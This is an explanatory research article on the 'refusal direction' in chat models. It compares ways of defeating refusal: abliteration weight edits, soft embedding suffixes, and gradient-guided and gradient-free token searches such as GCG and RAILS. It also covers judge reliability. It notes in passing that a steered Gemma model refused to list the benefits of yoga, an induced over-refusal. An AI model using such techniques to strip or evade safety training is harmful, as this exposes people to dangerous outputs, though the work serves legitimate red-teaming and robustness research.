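# Discrete token attacks and continuous embedding attacks on refusal in language models: reach, specificity and variation across seeds

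## What is a refusal direction, and what kinds of attack can reach it?

A chat model is a language model trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Getting past this refusal is called a jailbreak. Since 2024, researchers have traced much of refusal to a single direction in the model's internal states, called the refusal direction. Pushing the states along this direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Attackers, and researchers who imitate them to test a model, can try to reach this mechanism by editing the internal states, feeding the model input vectors that match no real text, or searching for strings of ordinary tokens. These methods differ considerably in the access they need and in how effectively they reach the mechanism.

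### From text to activations

Before the model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Each token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from the model's fixed vocabulary. The model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary, and replaces each token in the text with its embedding.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position the model holds one vector, the activation h. It starts out as the embedding, and each layer adds to it twice:

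h ← h + attention(activations at this and all earlier positions)

h ← h + MLP(h)

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream because both attention and the MLP add to it rather than replace it. After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into a score for each vocabulary item, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again.

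Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so text appended to a request can change every activation after it, including those from which the model starts its answer. The layers also accept any input vector of the right length, even if it isn't the embedding of a real token.

A chat model's software wraps each request in a few fixed marker tokens, some of which come between the request and the answer. At these positions the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply, so they are a natural place to look for refusal.

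### The difference of means

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked there. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at the markers after the request, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The length of r, written |r|, is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. The projection h·r̂ measures how far an activation h extends along the direction. The average projection is larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones by |r|, since r·r̂ = |r|.

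Removal subtracts from an activation its component along r̂:

h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂

The new projection is zero, because r̂·r̂ = 1, and everything at right angles to r̂ stays as it was. Addition shifts the activation by the whole vector:

h′ = h + r

Adding r moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and position, so that no later layer could reintroduce it. They added r at all positions, but only in the layer it came from. A preview post by the same group, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, used a slightly different form of addition, setting the projection onto the direction to its average value on harmful prompts.

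Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the average harmful activation is (5, 2) and the average harmless one is (1, 2). Their difference is r = (4, 0), and the unit vector is r̂ = (1, 0). An activation of (6, 3) has projection 6 onto r̂, and removing it leaves (0, 3). The average harmless activation has projection 1, so removal overshoots the harmless value by 1. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, lists this offset among the weaknesses of the original method and describes later variants that correct for it.

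Each combination of layer and marker position gives one candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate whose removal lowered refusal most on separate validation prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding it had to induce refusal, and removing it had to leave the model's output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Its layer also had to be in the first 80% of the network, because removing a direction taken near the output might only block the opening words of a refusal.

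### What removal and addition did

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To test the effect of removing the direction, they used 100 harmful instructions from the public test set JailbreakBench, none of which had been used to compute the direction. In Llama 3 8B, removing the direction reduced the share of answers containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a harm classifier labelled safe from 97% to 15%.

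In a test on 100 harmless instructions, adding the refusal direction made the models refuse. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This half of the result was less surprising. The group's preview post credits earlier work in which adding a harmfulness direction to another model, Vicuna 13B, raised its refusal of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points.

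The direction can also be removed permanently by subtracting the r̂ component from every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW. This has the same effect as removing the direction from each activation. Practitioners call such edits abliteration. The edited models' average loss on general benchmarks was below 1%, though Qwen 7B fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on the GSM8K mathematics test. All 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, some of which are close to topics that chat models refuse.

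The edit was less reliable in some settings than in the headline results. On the HarmBench test set, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when run without a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. With its default system prompt, which contains safety rules, it did so for 22.6%. The edited Qwen 7B had no such drop (74.8% without and 79.2% with). So at least in Llama 2, something besides this one direction seems able to sustain refusal.

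The term "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and Arditi and colleagues leave open whether it represents harm, danger or something with no plain name. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, find several distinct directions that act as a single control on refusal. The causal effect depends on which direction is removed. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) repeated the removal test on models that take spoken input and found that removing random directions had almost no effect on their tendency to refuse.

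Direction-based removal of refusal still works on newer models, though some resist it more. Young compared an earlier and a later release in five pairs of open models, using 972 harmful prompts. After removal, the later release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the earlier release's to 37 points above it. The outcome depended on the pair, the method and the search budget, and a later release date alone did not predict it.

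### Three places to attack

Removing the refusal direction means editing the model's activations. The attacker must have the model's weights and run a private copy, because an ordinary chat interface does not let users overwrite internal states. With this access, the attacker can directly set the activations' projection onto the refusal direction.

An attacker can also intervene one step earlier, at the input embeddings. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) appended a few vectors to a harmful request and adjusted them until the model became likely to begin its reply with an affirmative sentence. The vectors in this soft suffix need not match any token, so an attacker can't type it into a chat window. The attacker again needs a private copy of the model, including the embedding layer, and the means to compute derivatives through the network.

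Tokens are the most accessible place to attack a model, because anyone who can send it text can use a finished token attack. Schwinn and colleagues point out that such attacks can transfer directly to closed models. Finding an attack may require more access than using one. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the standard method, needs the weights of some model because it uses derivatives to shortlist token swaps.

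Embedding attacks and token attacks change the input, so they affect the projection onto the refusal direction only indirectly, through the model's layers. Most published attacks of either kind do not target the direction. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes GCG as a search that raises the probability that the reply begins with a chosen affirmative phrase. Whether the projection also falls during the search has to be measured.

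### With gradients and without

A gradient is the list of derivatives of a score with respect to each number in the input. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list, which shows what small change to the input would improve the score fastest. A gradient-free search uses only the score to compare candidate inputs, then keeps or recombines the better ones.

An attack that changes only tokens can still use gradients to guide its search, or it can work without them. *Pair-Aware Optimization* (2026) runs both kinds of search over real tokens with the same access to the model. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) describes RAILS, a token attack that uses neither weights nor gradients. RAILS is a random local search that repeatedly changes the current best string and scores the variants from the model's output logits.

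The remaining combination, tuning free vectors without gradients, is rarer. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) used it for a harmless purpose in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*. They tuned 50 free prompt vectors for RoBERTa, an older language model, on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, and they considered the total of 51,200 too many for a search by score alone. They instead searched a random 500-dimensional subspace with an evolution strategy, which samples a population of candidates and shifts its sampling towards the better ones. With a few labelled examples per task, this method beat gradient-based tuning of the same kind of prompt. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) gives the same reason for using a smaller space, that gradient-free methods typically converge less well as the number of dimensions grows.

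| | With gradients | Without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous** (free embeddings) | Embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues | Black-Box Tuning of Sun and colleagues, on benign tasks |
| **Discrete** (real tokens) | GCG | RAILS |

A soft suffix and a gradient-free token search are in diagonally opposite cells of this table. They differ in both the space they search and the information they use, so a gap between their results could come from either difference or both. Separating them requires also testing a method from at least one of the other two cells.

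*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) covers three of the four cells on the same models and prompts. It compares the soft-suffix attack with a version of GCG and with BEAST, a beam search over tokens that needs no token gradients. On Llama 2 7B, the soft suffix drew harmful answers to 49% of 520 requests, GCG to 38% and BEAST to 6%. Going from free vectors to tokens lowered the success rate by about 12 points, and going without gradients lowered it by another 32. On Vicuna 7B, the same steps lowered it by 17 and 4 points. On Llama 3.2 3B, GCG did better than the soft suffix, with 23% against 18%. These differences are only a rough guide because the attacks also vary in design, but they don't support the idea that one of the two factors always matters more.

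### Counting successes

All these percentages are attack success rates: the share of test prompts on which a judge counts the attack as successful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common version. For n prompts with up to K responses each,

ASR = (number of prompts with at least one response that passes the judge) / n

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01, this rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90. Schwinn and colleagues raised the success rate of their embedding attack from 68.5% to 100% by querying the model repeatedly during the optimisation and counting the attack as successful if any query succeeded.

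The simplest judge searches a reply for listed phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It counts the reply as a refusal if it finds one and counts the attack as a success otherwise. Harmfulness classifiers are language models that label the content of the reply as safe or unsafe. Some judges use a graded scale, giving zero to a refusal and scoring other replies for how specific and convincing they are. Arditi and colleagues use a measure that doesn't need a full reply. They add up the probabilities of the first tokens with which a given model tends to begin its refusals, and take the log-odds of the total P, log(P/(1 − P)). This is fast enough to compare many candidate directions, but it covers only the first token of the answer.

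A phrase list and a classifier can disagree in both directions about whether an attack succeeded. Asked to prove that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B explained that it is round, without using a refusal phrase or giving a harmful answer. An edited Qwen 72B opened with a standard refusal and then supplied the harmful outline. Nguyen and colleagues found that translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase matching and 2.7% by a graded judge. Of the 50 selected Vicuna replies they examined, 31 had only translated the request back into English. GCG on Vicuna succeeded 90% of the time by phrase matching and 34% by the graded judge.

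Li and colleagues found gaps of similar size among embedding attacks. The soft suffix on Llama 3.2 scored 82.69% by phrase matching but 18.08% when two language-model judges both had to find the reply harmful. Their own method, which alters the embeddings of the request itself, had the opposite gap on Qwen3, scoring 38.65% by phrase matching and 72.69% by the judges. Many of the harmful Qwen3 replies contained a warning or a word such as "illegal", so phrase matching counted them as refusals.

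Trained judges agree with human labels better than phrase matching does, though the size of the advantage varies. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), 93.0% of the replies that phrase matching flagged as refusals were refusals, but the method missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that the classifier Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 items, but in one random control condition it counted 32.3% of replies as jailbroken, far more than the raters did. Young cites evidence that phrase matching closely tracks a strong judge on unmodified models, so it may become less reliable mainly when someone has tampered with the model or its input, as every attack study does.

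An imperfect judge would do little harm to comparisons if it made the same errors everywhere. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what happens when it does not. Let a be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it passes by mistake. The expected measured rate is

s·a + f·(1 − a)

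In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected measurements are 0.60 and 0.46 because the judge's errors split differently between false positives and false negatives. They suspect that nonsense suffixes provoke strange replies that judges wrongly count as successes, which would inflate the measured success of token attacks in particular. Li and colleagues' counts show that the problem is at least as large for free embeddings under phrase matching. Replies that contained no refusal phrase but that both judges called safe made up 32.7% of the total for the soft suffix, 32.0% for GCG and 24.3% for BEAST.

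A harmful reply can result from a lowered projection on the refusal direction or from some other disturbance, and even a perfect judge could not distinguish the two because it would see only the reply. When a continuous attack defeats refusal and a gradient-free token attack on the same model does not, how much of the gap comes from the restriction to real tokens, and how much from the lack of gradients? When a token attack succeeds, does it work through the refusal direction, or by another route that may change with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a run?

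## How does an attack on the input embeddings reach the refusal direction?

An embedding attack alters the input vectors to change a score, such as the projection on the refusal direction. The attacker computes how the score responds to each number in the vectors, shifts every number slightly, and repeats. This works well largely because the attacker can adjust tens of thousands of numbers and may need to control only one, the score. For the same reason, the method would probably work on many directions unrelated to refusal.

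### One round of the attack

The attacker leaves the model's weights alone and appends a few free vectors to a harmful request. The attacker then chooses a loss, a single number to make as small as possible. It can measure the distance from a target answer, from a target projection or from a whole target activation:

L = −log p(target answer | request, free vectors)

L = (h·r̂ − c)²

L = |h − h\*|²

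In the second formula, c is the desired projection, such as the average on harmless prompts. In the third, h\* is a complete activation, such as one that a harmless request produces. Schwinn and colleagues used the first kind of loss, with an affirmative sentence as the target. *RAID* (2025) optimizes the suffix's embeddings with a loss that includes a term pushing them away from refusal directions and a term for fluency, then converts them into tokens.

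Each round begins with a forward pass, which gives the current loss. A backward pass then gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every number in the free vectors, and the attacker moves the vectors a small step the other way. Schwinn and colleagues used the update

e ← e − α·sign(∇L)

The sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each derivative, so each step moves every number in all the free vectors by the same small amount α.

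### From the projection back to the input

Let E be the table of free vectors, with E_ij the j-th number of the i-th vector. Let h(E) be the activation at the chosen layer and position, and s(E) = h(E)·r̂ its projection. By the chain rule,

∂s/∂E_ij = Σ_k r̂_k · ∂h_k/∂E_ij

The sum runs over the coordinates k of the activation. If J is the Jacobian, the table of all the derivatives ∂h_k/∂E_ij, then the whole gradient is Jᵀr̂. Multiplying by Jᵀ maps the refusal direction r̂, which has one entry per activation coordinate, to a vector with one entry for each number in the input. This vector changes whenever the input changes.

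A single backward pass gives the derivative of the projection with respect to every input coordinate, without building J. It starts with r̂ at the chosen layer and multiplies by the transposed Jacobian of one layer at a time until it reaches the embeddings. The other losses change only the starting vector, which is 2(h·r̂ − c)r̂ for the squared projection loss and 2(h − h\*) for the distance to a target activation.

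These derivatives are usually not zero. A free vector influences the markers after the request through attention, which gives every earlier position in view at least a little weight, and contributions along different paths need not cancel. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, changed the vectors at the start of a text and found no apparent loss of control over the continuation even with up to 100 other tokens in between, and only a logarithmic decline beyond that.

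Tiny derivatives can still be useful because their effects add up. Under the sign update, the predicted fall in a score is α times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Suppose there are 46,080 input numbers, the derivatives average 0.01 in absolute size, and each number moves by α = 0.001. The predicted fall is then 0.00001 per number on average, or about 0.46 in total.

The same algebra shows when an attack aimed at an affirmative answer will also lower the projection. For a plain gradient step of size η on the answer loss L, the projection changes to first order by

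Δs ≈ −η(∇s·∇L)

The projection falls if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, stays the same if they are at right angles, and rises if they point in opposite directions. An experimenter can compute both gradients at any point in the attack to check whether optimizing for an affirmative answer is also moving the refusal projection.

### 46,080 numbers and one target

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, has embeddings of 2,304 numbers, so an attacker who can freely choose 20 embedding vectors has 20 × 2,304 = 46,080 numbers to adjust. Setting the projection onto the refusal direction to a chosen value at one layer and position imposes one equation, which normally leaves a 46,079-dimensional surface of solutions. Matching a whole activation at one position imposes 2,304 equations and still leaves 43,776 dimensions. The number of equations equals the number of unknowns only when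 the attacker prescribes whole activations at 20 positions. This count doesn't guarantee that a solution exists, because the layers are nonlinear and some activations may be impossible to produce with any input.

Fort measured how far this freedom goes in practice. He added a perturbation to the vectors of the first *a* tokens, just after the embedding layer, and tried to make the model continue with an exact sequence of his choosing. In models of 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the longest sequence he could force grew in proportion to the number of vectors he controlled. If he used only a fraction f of each vector's coordinates, and asked the same perturbation to work on n different texts at once, the limit followed

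t_max = κ·f·a/n

κ is the number of output tokens that one fully controlled vector can determine. In a 70-million-parameter model with 512-number vectors, κ was about 24, so an attacker had to control about 21 input numbers for each token they forced. Across models, this number ranged from about 16 to 25.

At that rate, a 12-token affirmative opening would take 200 to 300 of the 46,080 numbers. Chat models that have learned to refuse may be harder to attack than the models Fort tested, but far more numbers are available than this estimate requires.

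Schwinn and colleagues found that even one free vector is often enough. In the first version of their paper, from February 2024, the rise from 68.5% to 100% with repeated queries came from 20 free vectors on Llama 2 7B, optimised separately for each request. With five vectors the rise was from 58.8% to 96.7%, and with one vector, which has 4,096 numbers in this model, it was from 53.8% to 89.4%.

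Using more vectors did not always make the attack more successful. When a single suffix was optimised for all requests together on Vicuna 7B, the final suffix succeeded on 85.4% of requests with one vector, 87.1% with five and 71.2% with 20. The researchers give no reason for this drop. Extra vectors also lowered success at recovering facts that a model had been trained to forget, and the researchers suspected that the attack was overfitting its target in that case.

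### Small steps and restarts

The gradient predicts the effect of a change δ by a straight-line approximation:

s(E + δ) ≈ s(E) + ∇s·δ

For small steps, the error in a gradient's prediction grows roughly with the square of the step, so halving the step halves the progress but quarters the error. Suppose a score is s = x², starting at x = 3. The derivative there is 6, which predicts that a step of 1 downwards will reduce the score from 9 to 3. The true value at x = 2 is 4, so the error is 1. If we instead take ten steps of 0.1 and recompute the derivative before each one, the predicted score is 3.9 and the error is 0.1. An embedding attack also recomputes the gradient after every step. A token swap can't be divided into smaller steps, because it replaces the whole token at once.

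Restarts from different random vectors should end at similar losses. In one dimension, a descent can easily get stuck in a shallow dip, but in 46,080 dimensions a point traps it only if no direction from that point lowers the loss. The solutions also form a large surface, so a random start can probably reach some of them, and successful runs then approach the same minimum loss. This argument is plausible for typical cases but may not hold for a particular model.

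There is little published evidence on how much the attack's results vary between seeds. In the first version of their paper, Schwinn and colleagues reported "no considerable dependency" on how they initialised the attack, and from then on they used one fixed starting string. They gave no figures by seed. In the final version, they made an exception for two specially hardened models, using a different starting text because it led to better replies. They noted that starting from one repeated character often made the model repeat that character. Li and colleagues give confidence intervals for their re-run of the attack, for example 44.8% to 53.7% on Llama 2 7B, but they obtained these by resampling the prompts. The intervals therefore show how much the result depends on the choice of requests and don't measure the spread between seeds.

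Even if different seeds did converge on the same loss, the resulting vectors could be very different. Any two points on the 46,079-dimensional surface have the same refusal projection but can differ in everything else the model computes. Equal final losses would therefore show that the optimiser is reliable, but not that the attack has the same effect inside the model on every run.

### The attack on safety-trained models

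The final version of the paper by Schwinn and colleagues, from late 2024, made embedding attacks a standard point of comparison. They took harmful requests from HarmBench and optimised free vectors for each one, with no limit on the vectors' size. HarmBench's classifier judged the replies. The attack succeeded on every request on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and on Llama 3 70B. Two of the five had undergone circuit breaking, a type of safety training that had stopped nearly all attacks in its developers' own tests. The average attack took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, while the token-based attacks in the comparison took 213 to 2,216 seconds.

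The attack also generalised across requests. A single suffix optimised on half of the requests worked on 91.6% of the other half for Llama 2 7B, and on 97.5% and 96.25% for the circuit-breaking versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Such a suffix can't merely encode the answer to one request, so it must exploit something that the model's refusals have in common. The refusal direction is an obvious candidate, but the experiment did not measure the projection onto it.

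The 100% figure again counts a success if any of the replies sampled during the optimisation, here 20, was harmful. According to the appendix, the researchers generated 100 tokens after the request, the free vectors and the target sentence. If this means that they supplied the affirmative opening, it will have made a harmful continuation more likely. In the stricter re-run by Li and colleagues, with one freely written final reply per request, the attack succeeded on only 18% to 49% of requests, depending on the model. The re-run also used different requests and mostly different models, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that an optimiser can make the target sentence likely much more often than it can obtain a useful harmful answer.

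### Refusal-escape directions

An attack on the embeddings might also end refusal by changing the request itself, so that the model no longer reads it as harmful. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, try to separate the two effects. They assume that, near a harmful input, only a limited set of input directions affects how the model interprets the harm. Call this subspace U, and let Y be an activation direction that leads from refusing to answering. They translate Y into input space with the Jacobian, as above, and subtract the part that lies in U:

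R = JᵀY − P_U(JᵀY)

P_U is the projection onto U. The remainder R is a refusal-escape direction. A small move along R pushes the model towards answering without changing, to first order, how it interprets the request. Unlike the refusal direction r, R lies in input space and differs from prompt to prompt.

To study such directions, Chen and colleagues collected 100 pairs of prompts for each combination of five models and five text-based attacks. Each pair had a request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. They lined up the embeddings of the two prompts, filled the gaps with zero vectors, and blended gradually from one to the other. This blending turns a finished token attack into a continuous path whose intermediate inputs correspond to no text.

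On this path, a judge model counted the attack as successful before the halfway point in a substantial share of cases, and within the first 5% in many. The two Qwen3 models tended to stop refusing almost immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 3 models typically stopped between 20% and 60% of the way along. This suggests that small continuous changes can break refusal even when the complete jailbreak looks very different from the request. However, the judge only had to label the reply as a non-refusal, so some early successes may have been confused or empty replies to an unnatural input.

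Their second result is weaker than it looks. They found that R accounted for nearly all of the local shift towards answering, with a ratio close to 1 across models and attacks. In the experiments, however, U was a single direction, computed from the original request and set to zero at all added positions. Three of the five attacks, including GCG, keep the request and add text around it. The request's own embeddings therefore stay constant along the path, so the path has no component in U and the ratio is 1 by construction. The other two attacks reword the request, but removing one direction out of tens of thousands would still rarely change the ratio much.

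The experiment on added positions is easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues inserted zero vectors into harmful prompts and found that the refusal-escape direction, which was zero by definition before the insertion, became sizeable. Each added position gives an attacker new input values to change, and these can influence the answer without altering the words of the request.

They also prove a limit on defences. If removing every refusal-escape direction near harmful inputs and answering harmless requests well require different behaviour from the attention and MLP layers, no setting of the weights can achieve both exactly. They don't prove that real models meet this condition. They also didn't compare successful attacks with failed ones, or suppress R to see whether attacks then fail. They derived the direction Y from the difference in output logits within each pair, so the results don't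 directly show what happened to the difference-of-means vector r.

### Aiming at other directions

Nothing in the chain rule depends on r̂ being the refusal direction. For any unit vector u in activation space, the gradient of the projection h·u is Jᵀu. With 46,080 inputs and 2,304 activation coordinates, J has far more columns than rows. If its rows are linearly independent, as one would expect, no direction has a zero gradient. For any small change Δh in the activation, the input change

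δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Δh

then produces it to first order. An attacker could probably raise or lower the projection on a direction for French text, for politeness, or on one drawn at random.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) applies the method to concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering what a model writes about. For each concept, it optimised four free vectors so that a model steered towards the concept would prefer replies without it, then tested the vectors on ten new instructions. The procedure is the usual one with different target replies in the loss, as it is for Fort's arbitrary continuations.

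When an embedding attack lowers the refusal projection to its usual value on harmless prompts, this shows only that the optimiser works and that the activation is sensitive to the input. The evidence that r has a special role in refusal comes from removing and adding the direction itself. If a harmful answer follows the attack, the lower projection may not have caused it, because the free vectors will also have changed many other features of the activations. Only a comparison with matched controls can separate these effects. The result also doesn't show that any text could have the same effect.

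Some directions require larger input changes than others. To first order, the smallest input change that moves the projection on u by one unit has length 1/|Jᵀu|. If the gradient Jᵀu has length 2 for one direction and 0.5 for another, the required changes have lengths 0.5 and 2. An attack without a size limit can reach both directions, so its success doesn't reveal the fourfold difference.

### Limits on the size of the change

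With a limit on size, success becomes more informative. Suppose that each input vector may move by at most ε. The largest first-order change in the projection on u is then

ε·Σ_i |g_i|

where g_i is the part of the gradient that belongs to the i-th vector. This budget may be enough for some directions and too small for others. If the refusal projection moved much further than the projection on comparable directions under the same limit, that would be evidence that the model is unusually sensitive along r.

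The limit ε has to suit the model, because the scale of the embeddings varies by a factor of about 3,000 across the models tested in *Steerable by Design*. A fixed ε could be negligible in one and enormous in another. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) set ε at 5% to 10% of the average length of a model's token embeddings. They trained five models to refuse despite attacks within this limit. The models then also resisted GCG and two other token attacks much better, though the test covered only 40 harmful requests. Small continuous attacks and token attacks therefore seem to exploit some of the same weaknesses, or at least to have a common remedy.

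Large changes to the embeddings can also damage the output. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter and found that larger perturbations were associated with less fluent text and fewer correct answers. An attacker who wants coherent replies may therefore have reason to stay near ordinary embeddings even without a formal limit.

Another kind of constraint limits the vectors to part of the embedding space. *Steerable by Design* and *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describe attacks in which each suffix vector is a weighted average of real token embeddings, with positive weights that add up to 1. This keeps the vectors inside the region that the vocabulary spans. Every real suffix of the same length is a corner of this region, but almost all of the region consists of mixtures that no one can type. The constraint normally doesn't reduce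 the number of dimensions, because a vocabulary contains far more tokens than an embedding has coordinates.

Li and colleagues show that an attack can draw harmful answers by shifting a request's embeddings so slightly that the closest text is still the original request. Their attack adds no vectors and penalises distance from the original embeddings. On four models, it drew harmful answers to between 72% and 79% of the 520 requests in the AdvBench test set, with up to four attempts per request. When they replaced each shifted vector with the token whose embedding pointed in the most similar direction, they recovered the original request exactly in every case.

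## Why do real tokens fall short of free embeddings?

A free embedding can be adjusted in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Token embeddings are fixed, so swapping one token for another moves the input a long way, usually in a direction far from the best one. This makes token attacks less effective, and the shortfall is called the discretisation gap. Rounding a finished soft suffix to the nearest tokens usually destroys the attack, while searching over real tokens from the start works much better.

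### How GCG picks a token

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It extends an older method, HotFlip, which swaps in the single token that the gradient ranks highest. *GlitchMiner* (2024) explains that GCG instead tests a large batch of candidates to make up for errors in the gradient's predictions.

Suppose the suffix has 20 tokens and the vocabulary 256,000. One backward pass gives the gradient g_i of the loss with respect to the embedding at each position i. For every token v in the vocabulary, GCG estimates how the loss would change if v replaced the current token:

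ΔL ≈ g_i·(e_v − e_i)

Here e_v and e_i are the embeddings of the new and the current token. Multiplying the 20 gradients by the embedding table gives all 5.12 million estimates without running the model again. GCG shortlists the most promising tokens for each position and draws a random batch of swaps from the shortlists. It runs the model on each resulting suffix, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and computes a new gradient.

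The gradient therefore only narrows the choice of swaps. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces it with a predicted gradient that takes less compute. The prediction doesn't have to be exact because the attack still chooses each swap by its true loss. Testing the candidates takes most of the compute. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) put the number of evaluations in the original setting at 256,000 per request, from 500 rounds of 512 candidates.

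### The best of 256,000 random directions

An idealised example shows how badly a vocabulary can fit the gradient. Gemma 2 2B has embeddings of 2,304 numbers and about 256,000 tokens. Let δ = e_v − e_i be the displacement that a swap causes, and θ the angle between δ and the direction of steepest descent. The predicted fall in the loss is

−g_i·δ = |g_i|·|δ|·cos θ

A free vector can always move with cos θ = 1. For tokens, assume that the displacements are isotropic, meaning that each is equally likely to point in any direction, and independent of one another. In n dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n, which is 1/48 here. Its distribution is close to normal. The largest of 256,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 512 about 3.0:

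best of 256,000: 4.6/48 ≈ 0.10

best of 512: 3.0/48 ≈ 0.06

Even the best token in the vocabulary moves the input at an angle of about 84 degrees to the desired direction, a cosine of 0.10. A swap of length 1 therefore covers 0.10 in that direction and 0.995 at right angles to it. A larger vocabulary would help very little, because the best cosine grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of tokens. Having 500 times as many tokens to choose from raises it only from 0.06 to 0.10.

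A step on free embeddings also moves all 20 suffix vectors at once, while a token swap changes only one. If the gradient has the same length at every position, the best of the 5.12 million possible swaps has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with the gradient of the whole suffix.

The second assumption is that the loss is linear. If it is, the sideways movement doesn't change the loss, and the best swap at a position lowers the loss by a tenth as much as a free step of equal length. If the loss is curved, the sideways movement can raise it. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and curvature adds 0.1ℓ² to the loss for a movement of length ℓ in any direction. A free step of length 1 lowers the loss by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while the best swap of the same length lowers it by 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Real losses curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so some swaps do better than predicted,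 but GCG can find these only by testing them.

The displacements are also not isotropic, because trained embeddings form clusters and all displacements from one position share the same starting point. If the displacements were spread over only 200 dimensions, the best cosine would be about 0.3 if the gradient lay within those dimensions and close to zero if it lay outside them. The best cosine in a real model could therefore be higher or lower than the figure of 0.10.

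Displacements also differ in length, and GCG's estimate multiplies length by cosine. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that a long displacement in a poor direction can therefore outrank a short one in a better direction. For example, a displacement of length 3 with cosine 0.05 scores 0.15, while one of length 1 with cosine 0.10 scores 0.10. But under the curved loss above, the longer displacement would raise the loss by 0.75.

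### How well the gradient ranks real tokens

In *Faster-GCG*, Li and colleagues compared GCG's predicted ranking of shortlisted tokens with their ranking by actual change in loss. Over 640 samples, the coefficient of agreement was 0.044, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean none. It rose to 0.285 when they added a penalty for tokens far from the current one. Replacing a token with a distant one therefore seems to cause part of the error, though the ranking remained poor even with the penalty.

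The figure of 0.044 understates the gradient's usefulness because it covers only tokens that the gradient had already selected. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) looked at a wider range of tokens while searching for text that activates learned directions inside Gemma 2 2B. Among swaps drawn from the 1,024 top-ranked tokens per position, those that helped were spread almost evenly over the ranks, but the top ranks held a disproportionate share of the total gain. Among swaps drawn from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens helped more often. So the gradient is useful as a coarse filter, but it can hardly order the tokens that pass.

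Cardoso and colleagues also found that the estimate's errors were systematic. It overrated certain common tokens and underrated others, mostly punctuation and formatting, even when these improved the result. This is further evidence against isotropy, since random displacements would not produce such a consistent bias.

Testing more candidates compensates for some of these errors. In the *Faster-GCG* experiments on Llama 2 7B, testing eight times as many candidates per round raised GCG's success rate from 58.2% to 65.5%.

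### Text that imitates a steering vector

A measurement of the discretisation gap should compare a soft suffix and a token suffix optimised for the same target on the same prompts. Akar (2026) made this comparison in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich on whether a suffix can reproduce the effect of a steering vector. Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

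Akar's method, ActGCG, starts with a difference of means v_ℓ for each of four layers. It runs the plain prompt through the model, adds αv_ℓ at the marker tokens between the prompt and the answer, and records the resulting activations t. The number α sets the strength of the steering. ActGCG then looks for a suffix that brings the unedited model's activations a as close as possible to t:

L = Σ |a_ℓ,p − t_ℓ,p|²

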